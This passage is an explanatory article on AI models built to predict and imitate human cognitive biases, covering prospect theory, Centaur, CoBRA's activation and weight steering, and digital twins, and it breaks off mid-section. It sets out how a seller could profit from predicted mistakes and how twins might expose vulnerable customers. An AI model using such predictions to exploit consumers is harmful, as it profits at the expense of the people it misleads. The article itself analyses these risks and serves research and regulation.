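# AI systems that imitate human biases: consumer manipulation, biased advice and policy testing

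## What it means for an AI system to imitate human biases

Developers design most AI systems to give good answers, such as the right diagnosis, the shortest route or the cheapest loan. They design a smaller group to predict the answer a person would actually give. If people tend to pick a more expensive loan because its monthly payment looks small, such a system should predict that choice. Shops and banks have an interest in these predictions, as do governments that want to test a form or a warning label before they print it.

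A behaviour model is any model trained to predict what a person will choose, including their mistakes. It may be a formula with two or three numbers, or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which learns from a vast amount of text to produce more text. A human simulator is a behaviour model that produces answers or actions in place of a person, for example by filling in a survey as a nurse in her forties would.

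### Bias and random error

The human biases that these AI systems imitate are cognitive biases, which are systematic, predictable departures of human judgment or choice from a stated standard. In writing about AI, "bias" often refers instead to unfair treatment of women, ethnic minorities or other groups.

Biases can be predicted because they are systematic. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein separate bias from random error, which they call noise, using the example of teams at a shooting arcade. One team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, while another team's shots scatter widely around it. An onlooker could bet on where the biased team's next shot will land, but would know very little about where the noisy team's will. Similarly, a behaviour model can learn how widely people's errors scatter, but it can predict a particular mistake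 only so far as people err in the same direction.

The same work then shows the target from the back, where the scatter is still visible but the bull's-eye is hidden, so the bias can't be seen. Calling a choice biased therefore requires someone to say what the bull's-eye was. That is easy for an estimate of a known quantity but much harder for a choice between two phone contracts, because people who agree completely on what customers do can still disagree on whether customers are making a mistake.

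People's judgments are both biased and noisy. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students put cash values on gambles in three sessions several days apart. For six gambles repeated in a later session, the old and new values had an average correlation of only 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. Yet when the chance of the larger outcome was at least 50%, all 25 students mostly avoided risk over gains and mostly sought it over losses. A model fitted to such data could predict the group's behavior well and still predict poorly what a particular student will answer next week.

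### The biases that matter most

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, traced many predictable errors to heuristics, rules of thumb that are generally quite useful but sometimes lead people badly wrong. Their best-known demonstration is of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to the number a person starts from. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

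Other biases come up as often in work on consumers and policy:

- Framing: people choose differently between the same options when the description changes, for instance from gains to losses.
- Loss aversion: a loss weighs more with people than a gain of the same size.
- Present bias: people give extra weight to costs and pleasures that arrive now, and so put off what they had planned to do.
- Default effects: people tend to stay with whatever option is already in place, a tendency that economists also call status quo bias.
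- Following the crowd or an authority: people take the choices of others, or an expert's word, as reason enough, even against their own evidence.

### A coin flip

Suppose that someone offers a single toss of a fair coin, which wins $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails. The expected value, meaning the average result over many tosses, is

0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = 55 − 50 = +5 dollars.

A model of an ideal chooser, here a person who takes any bet with a positive expected value, predicts that the person accepts.

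Prospect theory predicts otherwise. Tversky and Kahneman (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people judge a risky choice with a value function that is steeper for losses than for gains. What goes into that function is a change, not a total. As Kahneman and Tversky (1984) put it in discussing a $20 bet on a coin, people do not normally think of small outcomes as states of wealth. They think of winning and losing. The 1992 article put numbers on the theory, and the median student in it weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. For that person the bet is worth

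0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = 55 − 112.5 = −57.5,

and the behaviour model predicts refusal.

This sum leaves out two other parts of the theory. Each extra dollar counts for slightly less than the one before, so the fitted curve raises amounts to the power 0.88. People also don't weight outcomes exactly by their probabilities, and the fitted weights treat a 50% chance as about 42% for a gain and 45% for a loss. Including both gives the bet a value of about −32 on the theory's own scale, so the prediction still holds. The students' direct answers also support it, since the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

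The 2.25 figure comes from 25 people and is probably too high as a general estimate. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists later reviews that pool many studies. The estimate was 1.31 in a review of 17 studies of gambles, and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the method, in a review of 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. A 2024 review by Brown and colleagues gave an estimate above these but below 2.25. A behaviour model with the right bias can still get a choice wrong if the bias is the wrong size. Using a lower estimate from these reviews doesn't change the outcome of the $110 bet, since anyone who weighs losses more than 1.1 times as heavily as gains will refuse it. In the simple sum for a $150 prize, however, a person with a weight of 2.25 still refuses (75 − 112.5 = −37.5), while a person with a weight of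 1.31 accepts (75 − 65.5 = +9.5).

Whether refusing a favourable bet is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. Economists have long accepted that a cautious person may refuse one, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. Tversky and Kahneman reply that people respond too differently to gains and losses for that to be the explanation. Their reply is good for a financially comfortable person offered one small bet among many, but weaker for somebody who needs the $100 for this week's rent.

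### From a formula to a simulated person

For decades, behaviour models of this sort were formulas that covered only the situations their designers had in mind. An equation for how one person splits money with another has no variable for a third player or for whether the two are friends. Language models removed that limit, because anyone can describe a new situation to them in ordinary words.

The economist John Horton proposed in 2023 that researchers use language models as simulated economic agents. Such an agent is called *Homo silicus*, a play on *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory. In 1980 the economist Robert Lucas had already described artificial economies as laboratories for policies that would cost too much to try out in real ones. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), the current version of Horton's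 proposal, gives two reasons why the approach might work. The text that language models learn from is full of people haggling, complaining about prices and explaining their decisions. It also contains most published social science, including prospect theory.

A model that reproduces a human bias might simply be reciting a famous result. To check for this, Horton and colleagues took a survey from 1986 in which about 82% of respondents called it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. They varied the price and gave GPT-4 persona prompts (written descriptions of a person for a language model to act as) ranging from socialist to libertarian. With personas further to the right, GPT-4 generally rated the increase as less unfair, and it rated bigger increases as more unfair. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the shovels with other goods and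 when they asked for rewordings meant to break it. It became slightly less clear when the question was translated into ten languages.

Horton and colleagues' results on sharing money are less encouraging. Without a persona, four language models divided money quite differently from the human subjects of a well-known 2002 experiment, although that experiment was almost certainly in their training text. The match improved when the researchers used a mixture of selfish, fair-minded and efficiency-minded personas and set the proportions from human data. On a new set of games, the average squared error fell from 0.182 to 0.094. Horton and colleagues say that simulated results still need confirmation from real people. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.

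### Showing a bias and knowing about it

Three different things pass under the description "an AI system with human biases", and the same paper happens to contain an example of each.

A model can pick up a bias by accident. Horton and colleagues asked five language models to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, presenting each of four possible splits in turn as the current one. The prompts gave the simulated person views on road safety but no attachment to the status quo. All five models still leaned towards the current split. The researchers estimated that labelling a split as current multiplied its odds of being chosen over any other by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and about 1.4 for GPT-4o. Nobody had deliberately built in this bias, and an accidental bias may not match the human one in size or appear in the same situations.

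A developer can also produce a bias on purpose. In another of the experiments, the models put cash values on gambles. People who do this tend to be cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses, and to take risks over unlikely gains and likely losses, a pattern Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek showed it most clearly after the instruction "you are very bad at math", which does not mention risk or loss. Other developers use more than a prompt. Centaur is a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, and CoBRA is a method for setting how strongly a simulated person shows a given bias.

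Finally, a model can have learned about a bias without showing it. Without the remark about mathematics, the same three models more often valued the gambles at their expected value, as an ideal chooser would. They must still have learned the human pattern, because adding that one sentence produced it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, the less capable models in the test, strayed further from expected value. All of these models are now several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the distinction between learning about a bias and showing it does not depend on these particular models.

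Showing a bias and predicting it in people call for different tests. If an anchor skews a chatbot's answers, the chatbot may be a poor adviser, but this is weak evidence that it can predict which customers an anchor will sway. A chatbot that anchors never affect may still predict those customers very well. A test of whether a system could help a seller exploit people should therefore measure how well it predicts their mistakes, not whether it makes the same ones. The same system may also show a bias in one use and only describe it in another.

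### One prediction, several uses

Behaviour models can be considered dual-use, like a chemical that serves for both fertiliser and explosives, because people with opposite aims can use the same prediction of a mistake. In the coin flip example, being stuck with the bet feels like −57.5 to a person who is already committed to it and wants to get out. Paying a fee feels like a loss of 2.25 times the fee. The person will therefore pay up to 57.5 ÷ 2.25, or about $25.50, to be rid of a bet that is worth $5 on average. A seller who knows this can charge $25 and keep the bet, which leaves the customer $30 worse off on average. This is exploitation, which means profiting from a person's mistake at that person's expense.

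An adviser with the same model can predict that the customer will pay, and point out what the bet is worth. A regulator can require the seller to print that figure beside the fee, and can use the model to get a first idea of whether anyone would choose differently after reading it. The seller, the adviser and the regulator all rely on the same forecast, and it would be hard to publish a good behaviour model for the adviser and the regulator while keeping it from the seller.

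The symmetry is not complete, however, and where it fails it seems to favour the seller. To make money the seller needs to know only what the customer will do. It makes no difference whether paying the fee is an error, a matter of taste or a sensible precaution against a bad week. The adviser has to know which of these it is, because a warning to someone who has good reason to avoid the risk is bad advice. No behaviour model supplies that answer, for the same reason that nobody can see the bull's-eye from the back of the target. (How much of the seller's advantage survives competition is a question for economic theory.)

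The regulator often also needs to know the cause of the mistake, and researchers disagree about the causes of even the best-studied biases. The economist Ryan Oprea found that people show the fourfold pattern even when a gamble carries no risk because it pays the average of its outcomes for certain. Oprea concludes that the pattern reflects the difficulty of the problem and not only an attitude to risk. Banki and colleagues respond that the subjects had misunderstood the instructions and thought they were facing an ordinary lottery. A simpler label might prevent much of the mistake if Oprea is right, but very little of it if people simply hate losing. Two behaviour models could predict the same choices under the old label but different choices under the new one, which is the case the regulator cares about.

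## How a model is made to reproduce human mistakes

The way a developer builds a model partly determines how far a regulator can trust its forecast about a new label. The developer can write a persona prompt, train the model on records of what people actually chose, adjust it until it shows a bias of a chosen strength, or give it detailed information about one person.

### Describing a person in a prompt

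A persona prompt is the easiest method, because it needs no training or records. Language models readily adopt the tone of a pharmacist or an economist, but it is less clear whether they also make the mistakes such a person would make.

Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *CoBRA*, tried this out with the Asian Disease problem, a standard demonstration of framing. A disease threatens 600 people, so a programme that saves 200 of them has the same result as one under which 400 die. In this version the model saw one programme described by the lives saved and another by the deaths, and marked its preference on a five-point scale. Since the outcomes are identical, any preference counts as a framing effect. (The original experiment showed the two descriptions to separate groups and offered each group a gamble as the alternative, so this is a loose adaptation.)

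The researchers gave the problem to four models under three profiles. One profile described John Lin, a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people. Another was identical except that he was a professor of economics, and the third was blank. Each model answered 15 versions of the problem ten times under each profile, for 150 responses per condition.

The same profile produced different behaviour in different models. Mistral 7B leaned heavily towards the positive wording, while Gemma2 9B was closer to neutral. Changing John Lin's job also had no consistent effect. Earlier research suggests that economists are somewhat less susceptible to framing, so Liu and colleagues expected the professor to be less susceptible than the shopkeeper, and the shopkeeper to be closer to the blank profile. Only GPT-4o mini met both expectations, and with DeepSeek-V3 the professor was more susceptible than the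 shopkeeper.

No people took part in this pilot, so we can't tell which model came closest to a real pharmacist. The pilot does show that swapping one model for another may change the forecast from the same description, and AI companies replace their models often.

### Training on recorded choices

A developer can train a model on records of what people did instead of describing people to it. An early example came from chess. Ordinary chess programs look for the best move, and when a programmer weakens one for beginners, it tends to make blunders that no beginner would make. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen, Jon Kleinberg and Ashton Anderson presented Maia, a neural network trained on millions of online games to predict a human player's next move. They trained separate versions on players of different strengths, so that one predicts the errors of a weak amateur and another those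 of a good club player.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same idea to psychology. Its model, Centaur, learned from Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. Participants played slot machines with unknown odds, memorised lists, or chose between two products using expert ratings. The researchers rewrote every experiment by hand as plain text. Each document contains the instructions that a participant read and everything that happened in the session, with markers around each choice.

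Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Like other language models, Llama assigns a probability to each word or symbol that could come next. In training, the program went through each transcript and, wherever the participant had made a choice, calculated a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the choice the participant made).

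The penalty was 0.22 if the model had given the person's choice an 80% chance, and 1.61 if it had given it only 20%. The program then adjusted the model slightly to reduce the penalty and moved on. It scored only people's answers, so the model learned to predict them rather than recite the instructions people were given.

This formula doesn't take into account which answer is right. Suppose that 70% of people pick the worse of two slot machines. A model that gives the worse machine a 70% chance has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it a 10% chance has an average of 1.64. Training therefore pushes the model to make the mistake about as often as people do.

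Binz and colleagues kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. One pass through the data took about five days on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). Longer training made the model fit the training data too closely.

### How well Centaur predicts

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Its average penalty in the test was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised formulas that psychologists use for such tasks, such as prospect theory. This means that Centaur typically gave a 64% chance to the choice a person went on to make, and the formulas about 57%. Centaur beat the formulas in all but one experiment. The comparison was a little unfair to the formulas, though. *Not Yet AlphaFold for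 the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers normally fit such a formula to each person separately, whereas here one set of numbers was used for everybody.

Someone who wants to try out a new product or label will care more about experiments that were not in the model's training data. Psych-101 includes a game in which players send spaceships to other planets to find treasure. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people who had played the same game with magic carpets, and its penalty was 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised formula. They also tested it on a game with three slot machines, when the training data had only games with two machines or more than three. Here the penalty was 0.42 for Centaur and 0.98 for the formula. Logical reasoning was the hardest of these tests, because the researchers had kept all such problems out of the training data.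 Centaur still improved on Llama (1.65 against 1.92), but the typical probability given to a person's actual answer rose only from about 15% to about 19%.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes Centaur as up to 64% accurate across a series of experiments, but that figure comes from a single study and is unrelated to the 64% above. Participants in the study had to predict the moves of other players in simple strategic games. Some of those players were people, and others were artificial agents whose moves statistically matched theirs. Participants predicted the people well and the artificial agents badly. Centaur, in the participant's role, was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the artificial agents. Binz and colleagues count the low figure in Centaur's favour because a model of human behaviour should fail where humans fail.

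### The critics and the reply

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues looked for tasks where people fail and Centaur does not. According to a *Science* news story, reposted by Kritik Bakis as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people commonly recall about seven. In a reaction-time test, a prompt could get it to respond in 1 millisecond, far faster than any person.

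These results follow from how language models work. A model can use the whole prompt at once, so nothing makes it forget the eighth digit unless its training data included people forgetting it in a similar task. The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. This matters for predicting consumer behavior because limits of memory and attention cause some of consumers' costliest mistakes, such as forgetting to cancel a free trial.

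Other critics suspect that Centaur barely uses the description of the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best and removed the instructions. Centaur still beat the specialised formulas on all four, and it beat them on two when given only the sequence of choices. A model can do this because people's button presses follow patterns, such as a habit of repeating or alternating, which it can exploit without information about what the buttons mean. Centaur did predict better with the full text, so it makes some use of the description.

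Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur kept predicting the participants' actual choices, which Liu and Ding regard as a failure to understand the instruction. That seems too harsh, because the rest of the transcript still showed a participant who did not always press J, and a good predictor would base its predictions on those choices rather than on the instruction.

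The most serious criticism for anyone who wants a human simulator comes from Namazova and colleagues, who distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole series of choices. Imagine a game with two slot machines in which the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. A crude model that always expects the player to repeat the last choice will be right on most turns, because it sees each real choice before predicting the next one. Left to play by itself, it would stay with its first machine for ever. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game on its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Plain Llama had predicted single choices less well but adapted more convincingly. (The standard of comparison here was a common learning formula and not human players.)

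They also tested Centaur on a slot machine game from its own training data. People explore more in this game when they have more turns left, but Centaur's simulated players did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored an average of 54.1 in the same game, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored about as much as people did. The two teams summarised the games differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

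A seller who can watch a customer's real clicks only needs to predict the next choice, which is what Centaur does best. A regulator testing a form that nobody has filled in yet has no real choices to give the model, and so must rely on its weaker ability to simulate behavior without them.

Centaur's developers have answered some of these objections. Other cognitive scientists objected in The New York Times (2025) that prediction without a theory explains nothing about the mind, and Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory. He hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories and planned to make the training data five times larger, but none of this addresses the objection about the 256 digits. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Psychologists would see that as a serious flaw, but many sellers would be happy with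 such a model.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on Centaur, accept in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* that Centaur differs from people in places, but argue that it can still be useful. They had AI agents invent theories of how people choose between two products with up to five ratings each, and used Centaur in place of participants to decide between the theories. They then tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories had mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034. A textbook rule that relies on the most trustworthy rating had an error of 0.110, and one that picks the product that wins on more ratings had an error of 0.161. The better theory was therefore off by very roughly 14 percentage points in predicting the share of people who would choose a product, and the better textbook rule by about 33. Theories that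 the same system had developed with human participants did only slightly better, with an error of 0.018.

Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator used in this way only needs to get the differences between the rival theories right, and can be wrong about much else. They also note that the task was close to Centaur's training data, and recommend switching to human participants once an experiment moves away from that data. A regulator testing an unfamiliar kind of label may therefore need human participants.

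### Setting a bias to a chosen strength

Centaur reproduces the mistakes in its data at the strength they occur there. A researcher may instead want to know what would happen if people followed the crowd a little more or less. Liu and colleagues built CoBRA for this purpose after their pilot with John Lin.

The user sets a target, such as a framing effect of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. CoBRA then puts the simulated person through text versions of classic experiments and calculates the Cognitive Bias Index, its measure of how strongly the answers show the bias. If the index differs from the target, CoBRA adjusts the model and measures again until the two match.

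CoBRA covers four biases, each with two experiments. One is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what a person already believes.

| Bias | Experiment | What the simulated person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Authority effect | Milgram's obedience study | Rate a claim, such as that the Earth is flat, made by an expert or institution |
| Authority effect | Stanford prison study | Decide, as a guard or manager, how to treat people who refuse orders |
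| Bandwagon effect | Asch's line study | Judge a claim that everyone else in the room accepts |
| Bandwagon effect | Hotel towel study | Respond to the news that 75% of guests reuse their towels |
| Confirmation bias | Wason's card task | Choose which cards to turn over to test a rule |
| Confirmation bias | Biased information study | Evaluate articles on whether the death penalty deters crime |
| Framing effect | Asian Disease problem | Choose between lives saved and deaths |
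| Framing effect | Investment and insurance study | Respond to car insurance described as protection or as avoiding a risk |

Every question has five possible answers, which score from 4 for the most biased to 0 for the least. To calculate the index, CoBRA multiplies each score by the probability that the model gives that answer, adds up the results, and averages over different wordings of the question. Suppose that the probabilities for one wording, from the most biased answer to the least, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. The score is

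4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.05 = 2.95.

If a second wording scores 3.00, the index is 2.975. The real tests use many more wordings, 75 for the Milgram experiment, and shuffle the order of the answers in case the model tends to pick option A whatever answer it contains.

CoBRA can adjust the model in three places. The simplest is the prompt, which might include an instruction to pretend to have an authority bias of 35%, where 0% means never trusting authority figures and 100% means always trusting them.

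Another possibility is to change the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes while processing a text. Liu and colleagues recorded the activations for the same scenarios under three conditions: with an instruction to show the bias, with an instruction to resist it, and with neither. From the differences they extracted the direction in which the numbers move as the bias grows. While the simulated person is answering, CoBRA adds a multiple of that direction:

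new activations = old activations + λ × bias direction.

A larger λ should produce a stronger bias. A variant adds less when the text has little to do with the bias. Many models refuse when told to act biased, so a simple comparison could have picked up the direction for refusal instead of bias. The condition without an instruction is included to avoid this.

CoBRA can also change the model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the model on biased answers and another on answers that resist the bias, then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's. Adding a positive multiple of this difference to the original model's weights makes the model more biased, and adding a negative multiple makes it less biased.

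Liu and colleagues tested these methods on four fairly small open models. For each bias, they set the strength with one experiment and measured the result with the other. The models agreed with each other much more than they did without CoBRA. They also checked whether a higher setting gave a higher index, using a rank correlation in which 1 means that it always did. The correlation averaged 0.94 for the simple change to activations, 0.91 for fine-tuning and 0.86 for the numbered prompt. For ordinary descriptions, from "no authority bias" to "extreme authority bias", it was mostly below 0.7, and the index hardly moved. The numbered prompt covered the widest range, about 2.6 of the 4 points, but in uneven jumps. Control was poorest on Wason's card task, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.75 depending on the method.

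These results show that CoBRA can move a model's answers up and down a scale, but not where people are on that scale. Milgram's subjects believed they were giving another person electric shocks, which is very different from rating a sentence about a flat Earth. A researcher who wants a simulated shopper to be as biased as a real one would still have to put the same questions to real shoppers. CoBRA also controls only one bias at a time, while a sales page may use several at once.

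Some evidence suggests that the settings carry over to freer tasks. Liu and colleagues showed simulated social media users up to 15 gloomy posts and asked each to write its own. As expected, the higher a user's bandwagon setting, the gloomier its post. When the researchers instead described the users in words, as having little or much bandwagon effect, the results overlapped. They warn that agents with a programmed bandwagon effect could also be useful for deceptive marketing.

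### Building a twin of one person

A digital twin is a human simulator built from data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would. The usual method is a much longer persona prompt, with real information instead of invented details. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each, then gave a language model a person's full transcript whenever it had to answer as that person. Olivier Toubia and colleagues used surveys instead, and in 2025 they published about 2,000 Americans' answers to some 500 questions so that others could build twins from them.

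Instead of interviewing customers, a company can use the data it already has. It can summarise a customer's purchases, searches and returns in a prompt, or it can train a model on many customers' histories to predict the next purchase, as Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict the next button press. People in interviews may be wrong about why they buy things, while a list of purchases gives no reasons and often leaves out what else the customer looked at. Direct comparisons are needed to measure how closely digital twins match the people they represent.

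Centaur does not simulate any particular person. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using similar models to simulate chosen profiles, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. But Binz and colleagues list individual differences among the gaps in Psych-101, and hope to add details such as age, personality and income later. They also say that its participants come disproportionately from rich Western countries.

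### Who can build one

The methods make quite different demands:

| Method | Data about people | Access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | None to write it, but human answers to check it | Any chatbot |
| Training on recorded choices | A large number of choices, with what each person saw | A model that the developer can retrain, and a powerful GPU |
| CoBRA | None to set a bias, but human answers to set it at a human level | Any chatbot for the numbered prompt, a downloadable model for the rest |
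| Digital twin | Long interviews, surveys or purchase records for each person | Any chatbot if the data fit in the prompt |

Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. Centaur was trained for five days on a single GPU, which probably costs a few hundred dollars to rent for that long. People who only want to use the model can download it and, according to the project page for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, run it on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A smaller version runs on hardware that Google lends out free, though Binz and colleagues found it less reliable on unfamiliar experiments. Models that can be reached only through a company's website can also be used this way. Liu and colleagues tried the numbered prompt on four such models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini, and in the Milgram test the correlation between setting and bias ranged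 from 0.87 to 1.00.

Evidence from one game suggests that a capable general model with good background material could replace a specially trained one for some purposes. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models written information about the structure of a game from the Centaur tests. Without any training on people's choices, these models fit human players' choices almost as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

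Data are harder to get than models. Psych-101 contains data from people playing games in psychology experiments. A large online shop has records of how its customers spend real money, and can often see which page or price each customer saw first. It can also change the page and record how customers respond, which gives it the examples of changed conditions that Centaur's critics say are missing. A regulator or consumer group can download the same models, but must pay people to answer questions or obtain the records from the companies that hold them.

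## Comparisons with real people: do the models make the same mistakes?

Researchers check a human simulator by asking it and real people the same questions. Its fidelity is how closely the two sets of answers match, and this can be high in one respect and low in another.

### Four ways to match people

A simulator can match people's average answer, the spread of their answers, the answers of particular individuals, or the treatment effect, which is how much a change such as a new label alters what people do.

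Suppose that four customers rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to buy an extended warranty, and answer 2, 3, 5 and 6. The shop then prints the total cost on the offer, and every answer falls by one point. Four imaginary simulators predict the answers of the same customers, in the same order:

| | Old offer | New offer | Average | Spread | Individuals | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
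| Real customers | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | | | | |
| Simulator A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Right at first | None | No differences | Missed |
| Simulator B | 6, 5, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 2, 1 | Right | Right | Order reversed | Right |
| Simulator C | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 3 too high | Right | Order right, all 3 too high | Right |
| Simulator D | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | Right at first | Right | Right at first | Missed |

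A regulator who wants to know how the printed cost affects customers could rely on simulator B, even though B is wrong about every customer. Simulator D would mislead the regulator despite its perfect score on the old offer. A seller looking for the most likely buyers would do well with C or D but badly with B.

Researchers usually measure the match with individuals in two ways. One is accuracy:

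accuracy = 1 − (average distance between prediction and answer ÷ length of the scale).

On the old offer, A's predictions miss by 2, 1, 1 and 2 points, so its accuracy is 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85. B and C both miss by 3 points on average, so their accuracy is 0.70. The other measure is the correlation between predictions and answers across people, which is 1 for C and −1 for B. A has no information about any of the customers, yet it is more accurate than C, which ranks them perfectly. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can tell people apart.

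### Twins of 1,784 Americans

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies that put the same questions to returning members of Toubia's survey panel and to their digital twins. The preregistered studies covered 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to interest in a job. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with the person's earlier survey answers. For comparison, the researchers also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about the person, and with no personal information.

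| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation without personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

Hundreds of extra answers therefore improved accuracy almost not at all and raised the correlation only a little. The twins' average answer was off by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from a survey of ten people. Their answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

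People are hard to predict, which is part of the problem. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' answers to each question, and the correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. Without any answers to the new question, the twins did as well on this measure as a statistical model trained on about 180 people. That could be very useful to a company with no data on a new product.

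Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' errors and describe five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: on a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.252 away from those of the people they represented, but only 0.175 away from those of the model with no personal information.
- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of the model with only demographic facts.
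- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological bias: twins gave more trusting answers about other people and more favourable ones about technology, including hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. They also favoured government regulation of fees and surcharges more than people did, which is awkward for a regulator who wants to consult them about it.
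- Hyper-rationality: twins knew more than people and reasoned better.

Hyper-rationality matters most for predicting mistakes. On questions with objectively correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge where people did not. They also failed to reproduce two well-known shopping errors. In the attraction effect, a product becomes more popular when the shop adds a slightly worse version of it, and in the compromise effect, people favour the middle option.

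The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment, but not in a new one that the researchers designed. This suggests that the model had learned the published result from its training text. A regulator's new form, like the new experiment, would not be in that text, so success on famous experiments should not be very reassuring.

The researchers also asked 68 respondents, mainly academics and managers, to forecast the results of five of the experiments. The treatment effect in people was within the range of their forecasts all five times, but the effect in twins was outside it three times. So people who know the field may have trouble predicting where a twin will be wrong.

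### Better results from a German panel

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They tested the twins of 500 people on 183 questions kept out of the prompts. The models were Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, all small enough to run on one GPU.

Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%, but its correlation in that setup was only 0.502. Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.590, with an accuracy of 76.7%. The twins' spread was also close to the human spread, averaging 99% of it for Qwen 3, 88% for Gemma 4 and 107% for Ministral 3.

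The correlation is about three times the one in the American studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann think this is because the German survey contains more information about individuals per question. The choice of test questions probably matters too. They were a random selection from the same survey as the questions in the prompts. Only about 4% were about attitudes, values or personality, while most concerned migration, housing, work, income and similar subjects. A person's other answers often reveal facts of this kind. For example, someone's job and rent reveal a good deal about their income.

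None of the questions tested a cognitive bias, so the results don't show that the twins would make the same mistakes as their owners. A company with long customer records could still use such a twin to guess at circumstances, such as money trouble, that make a person easier to exploit.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, tested digital twins on a building-products company's real mailers, video advertisements and marketing claims. They interviewed 293 American homeowners, built a twin from each interview, and asked both people and twins to explain their responses. The twins predicted responses better than models given only demographic facts. But people relied more on quick, intuitive reactions, while the twins reasoned more deliberately, especially about images and videos. Predictions of ratings improved when the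 researchers gave the twin the person's response to one similar task. A company that records clicks could easily provide this kind of data.

### Simulated shoppers and purchase intent

Companies often only want to know which of several product ideas people like best, and don't need to predict individuals. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict this, using 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the participants' demographic details and the same product descriptions.

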